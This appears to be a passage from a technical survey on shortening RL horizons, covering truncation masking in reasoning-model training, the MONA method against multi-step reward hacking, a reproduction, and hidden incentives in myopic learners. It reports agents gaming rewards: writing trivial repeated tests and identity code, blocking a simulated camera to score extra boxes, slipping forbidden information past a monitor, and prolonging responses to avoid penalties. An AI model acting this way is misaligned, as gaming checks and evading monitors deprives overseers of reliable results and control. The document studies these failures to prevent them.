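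Developers often mask truncated responses, which means leaving them out of the policy update. *DAPO* (2025) recommends this because penalizing responses for length alone adds noise to the rewards. The benefit seems to depend on the token limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking helped most at the first and shortest limit, helped less at 16,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and lowered performance at 32,000. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) likewise found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 masking mainly made responses longer.

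He and colleagues compared three treatments of truncated responses, using GRPO and the 8,000-token limit. The first gave them a reward of zero, as usual. The second removed them from both the group average and the policy update, and the third removed them only from the policy update. The second treatment raised accuracy among finished responses, but the share of truncated responses grew steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what its developers wanted. Under the second treatment, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage whenever another finished response in the group is correct, while a truncated response gets no penalty. Training therefore encourages the model to keep writing when its answer may be wrong. The third treatment gave results between those of the other two.

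When He and colleagues tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which cuts off few responses, all three treatments had the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME. The model trained without masking needed fewer tokens, so they left masking out of their final method.

The short limit did not permanently prevent long reasoning. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained a model with an 8,000-token limit for 540 steps and then raised the limit to 16,000. Its responses immediately began to lengthen, and its accuracy rose. About 500 steps later, it was as accurate as a model trained with the 16,000-token limit from the start, and the shorter early responses had saved about 100 hours of training.

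## Experiments that shorten the horizon to prevent reward hacking

In the research covered so far, a shortened target was good if it led to the same policy as the full return. That standard fails when the reward is flawed. If an agent can earn a high return in a way its designers do not want, training it on a target that includes every later reward reinforces that behaviour. A shorter horizon may then produce better behaviour, even though the agent earns less measured reward.

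*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the high return together but not separately. For example, an agent might first block a sensor, which earns nothing, and then do something the sensor would have stopped. The agent learns to block the sensor only if training passes the later reward back to that action. Multi-step hacks can be harder to detect, because each action may look harmless and the early ones can undermine the checks on later ones.

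### One-step training with an overseer's approval

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent maximises only the reward for its next action, but that reward has two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t,a_t)=r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI model. The target keeps only the first reward and replaces later rewards with the overseer's forecast, whereas a bootstrapped target would use the learner's own value estimate.

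The formula has the same form as heuristic-guided horizon reduction at $\lambda=0$, but MONA also requires that the approval not depend on what actually happens after the action. A value network trained on observed returns learns which actions lead to high measured reward, including actions that set up a hack. An overseer who predicts the consequences without observing them approves of an action if it fits a plan the overseer understands and considers good.

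Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting incentives, using a diagram with arrows from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all later states and rewards lie on such a path, but in MONA only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval do. The agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a hack for later, even if it knows how to carry it out. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

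Two other results concern how capable a MONA agent can be. If the approval equals the next state's value under an optimal policy, the agent's policy is optimal. If it equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results measure success by the original reward, so they do not show that the agent is safe. When that reward is flawed, the optimal policy may exploit the flaw, and approval based on that policy's values would reward the hacking.

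### Writing tests, then code

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much.

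Farquhar and colleagues gave the same rewards to an ordinary agent and a MONA agent. The only difference was that ordinary training also counted the reward for the code toward the earlier step of writing the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. This code was eight characters shorter than a correct solution, so it earned 0.016 more reward under the length penalty. Later in training, the agent usually repeated one test and returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved the higher measured return, but MONA's code did much better on held-out, high-quality tests.

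The grades for the tests did not prevent the hack by themselves, because the ordinary agent received them too. They also don't explain why MONA's tests were better, since ten copies of one correct test would have earned full marks and simple tests are easier to get right. MONA removed the additional reward for trivial tests, and the model probably kept its existing habit of writing more varied ones. The same approval might therefore work less well for a model without that habit.

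The researchers also told the model it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They believe this affected what it tried during training. In a second experiment, ordinary training taught a model to get forbidden information past a monitor, but MONA did not. Both language-model experiments had only two steps per episode, so they give no direct evidence about long tasks.

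### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world on a 4×4 grid, allowed longer episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, the episode doesn't end when a box goes in, and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

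Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer with a second reward function that penalises the second box. They computed the best policy for this intended reward and used that policy's value for the next state as the approval.

Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps, the hack takes 16, and a first step toward the camera takes one step to undo. The table shows how a one-step learner would score its first move.

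| In place of the tail | Step toward the hole | Step toward blocking the camera | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.01 | −0.01 | Neither |
| Accurate forecast of the measured reward | 0.94 | 1.84 | Camera |
| Approval, assuming intended behaviour afterwards | 0.94 | 0.92 | Hole |

Each row uses the same learner and horizon, but the agent is useless with the first substitute for the tail, hacks the reward with the second and behaves as intended with the third. The substitute therefore determines both how useful and how safe the agent is. An accurate forecast of the measured reward produces the hack, although it would be ideal if the reward were correct.

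Farquhar and colleagues then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps the agent takes into account. For each horizon, they plotted how often the agent failed, behaved as intended or hacked across different starting positions. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one step and hacked more often as the horizon grew.

When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, possibly because the approval values for right and wrong steps are so close. In the example, the correct first step scores only 0.02 higher than the wrong one. If each approval value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent prefers the wrong step 8% of the time. At 0.9, the highest noise level with results described, this rises to 49%. A longer horizon includes the actual reward of 1 for the first box, which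 is easier to distinguish from noise, but a horizon that is too long also includes the reward for the second box.

Even with very noisy approval, the agent performed well at some horizons without hacking. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval.

The safe horizon also depended on how difficult the hack was. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the number needed to block the camera varied from one to three. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer its horizon could be before it began to hack. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon without a plot showing where hacking begins.

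Farquhar and colleagues point out that a horizon shorter than the hack does not guarantee safety either. If the first part of a hack scores well by itself, the agent may carry it out for that reward, and the remaining steps may then fall within its horizon.

These gridworld results come from exact planning, but neural networks trained with PPO showed the same contrast between ordinary training and MONA. When MONA training started from a policy that always hacked, the policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA therefore changes which behaviour training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

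The main weakness of the gridworld evidence is that the researchers calculated the approval from a correct reward function, which a developer with a flawed reward doesn't have. The experiments show that good approval prevents this hack, but not whether a real overseer could provide it.

### Approval based on actual outcomes

In the monitoring task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what happened next. After the agent's first step, a separate model that was no longer learning finished the episode, and they used the resulting reward as the approval. Reward hacking returned, even though the agent still optimised only one step.

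This approval is a Monte Carlo estimate of the measured reward over the rest of the episode, so it includes the reward from a successful hack. The agent could no longer benefit from cooperating with its later self, but it could influence the second model, which finished the episode. In the test-writing task, the same method would reward trivial tests whenever they helped the second model write code that passed.

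The researchers rank six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Remaining risk of multi-step hacking |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Low, but the agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Low if the overseer approves only of actions whose benefit it understands |
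| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and report only its high reward |
| Finishes the task itself and observes the reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment and uses the full return | The same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

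The language-model experiments used the second method, and the failed attempt resembles the fourth. Methods lower in the table let the agent find better plans than the overseer could think of, but they also reward more of the hacks the overseer would miss. Farquhar and colleagues leave a systematic comparison to future work.

### A reproduction with learned approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent reproduction from March 2026, Heath (2026) reports that the ordinary PPO agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With approval from the correct reward function, which Heath calls oracle approval, MONA hacked in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from result files that the original researchers released, so they confirm what the original runs found but are not evidence from new training runs.

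Heath's own experiments replaced the oracle with learned approval. One classifier predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability of a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely completes the task has few opportunities to hack. Heath acknowledges that longer training could either improve performance or cause the agent to hack again.

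The design also loses one of MONA's main advantages. MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer cannot recognise a hack, but to train the second classifier, someone has to label examples of the hack. Both classifiers also learn from how recorded episodes turned out, so their approval depends more on outcomes than an overseer's unaided prediction would.

### Lower reward and single-step hacks

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it does not maximise the total. If the reward is badly flawed, this loss matters little, and in the test-writing task the code improved. If the reward is accurate, the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably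 not have approved of it.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer instead of solving the problem. This hack happens entirely within the second step, so shortening the horizon does not remove the incentive for it.

The definition of a step therefore matters as much as the number of steps. If one step is writing an entire program, an agent can fit a complicated hack inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to cause unacceptable harm. They expect this to become a severe restriction for highly capable agents, whose individual actions can do more.

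In 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They also warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, because the agent may learn to hide the unwanted behaviour.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted behaviour

The incentive theorem describes which behavior training rewards, but this does not fully determine how the trained agent behaves. A language model may already be able to plan before this training begins. The agent may also need to think about an action's long-term consequences to predict whether an overseer will approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model with an established character might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning did not encourage.

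Even simple learners can act for future rewards when their discount factor is zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But a learner with $\gamma=0$ should always defect, because defecting earns more at the current step, so cooperation in this test is the sign of unintended far-sighted behaviour.

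Q-learning with $\gamma=0$ failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The learner could not observe its previous action. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But it usually repeated its last action, so its rewards came mostly from defection after defection (−0.5) and cooperation after cooperation (0). This correlation sometimes kept the two estimated values close enough for cooperation to persist.

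A simple policy-gradient learner with $\gamma=0$ passed the test until Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimised only the current reward, but those that had been cooperating tended to score higher at selection, so large populations often learned to cooperate. Similarly, developers who choose between several MONA-trained agents by total measured return might select one that hacks over many steps, even though its training target covered only one.

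As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the system's predictions more accurate but also caused users' interests to change faster and further.
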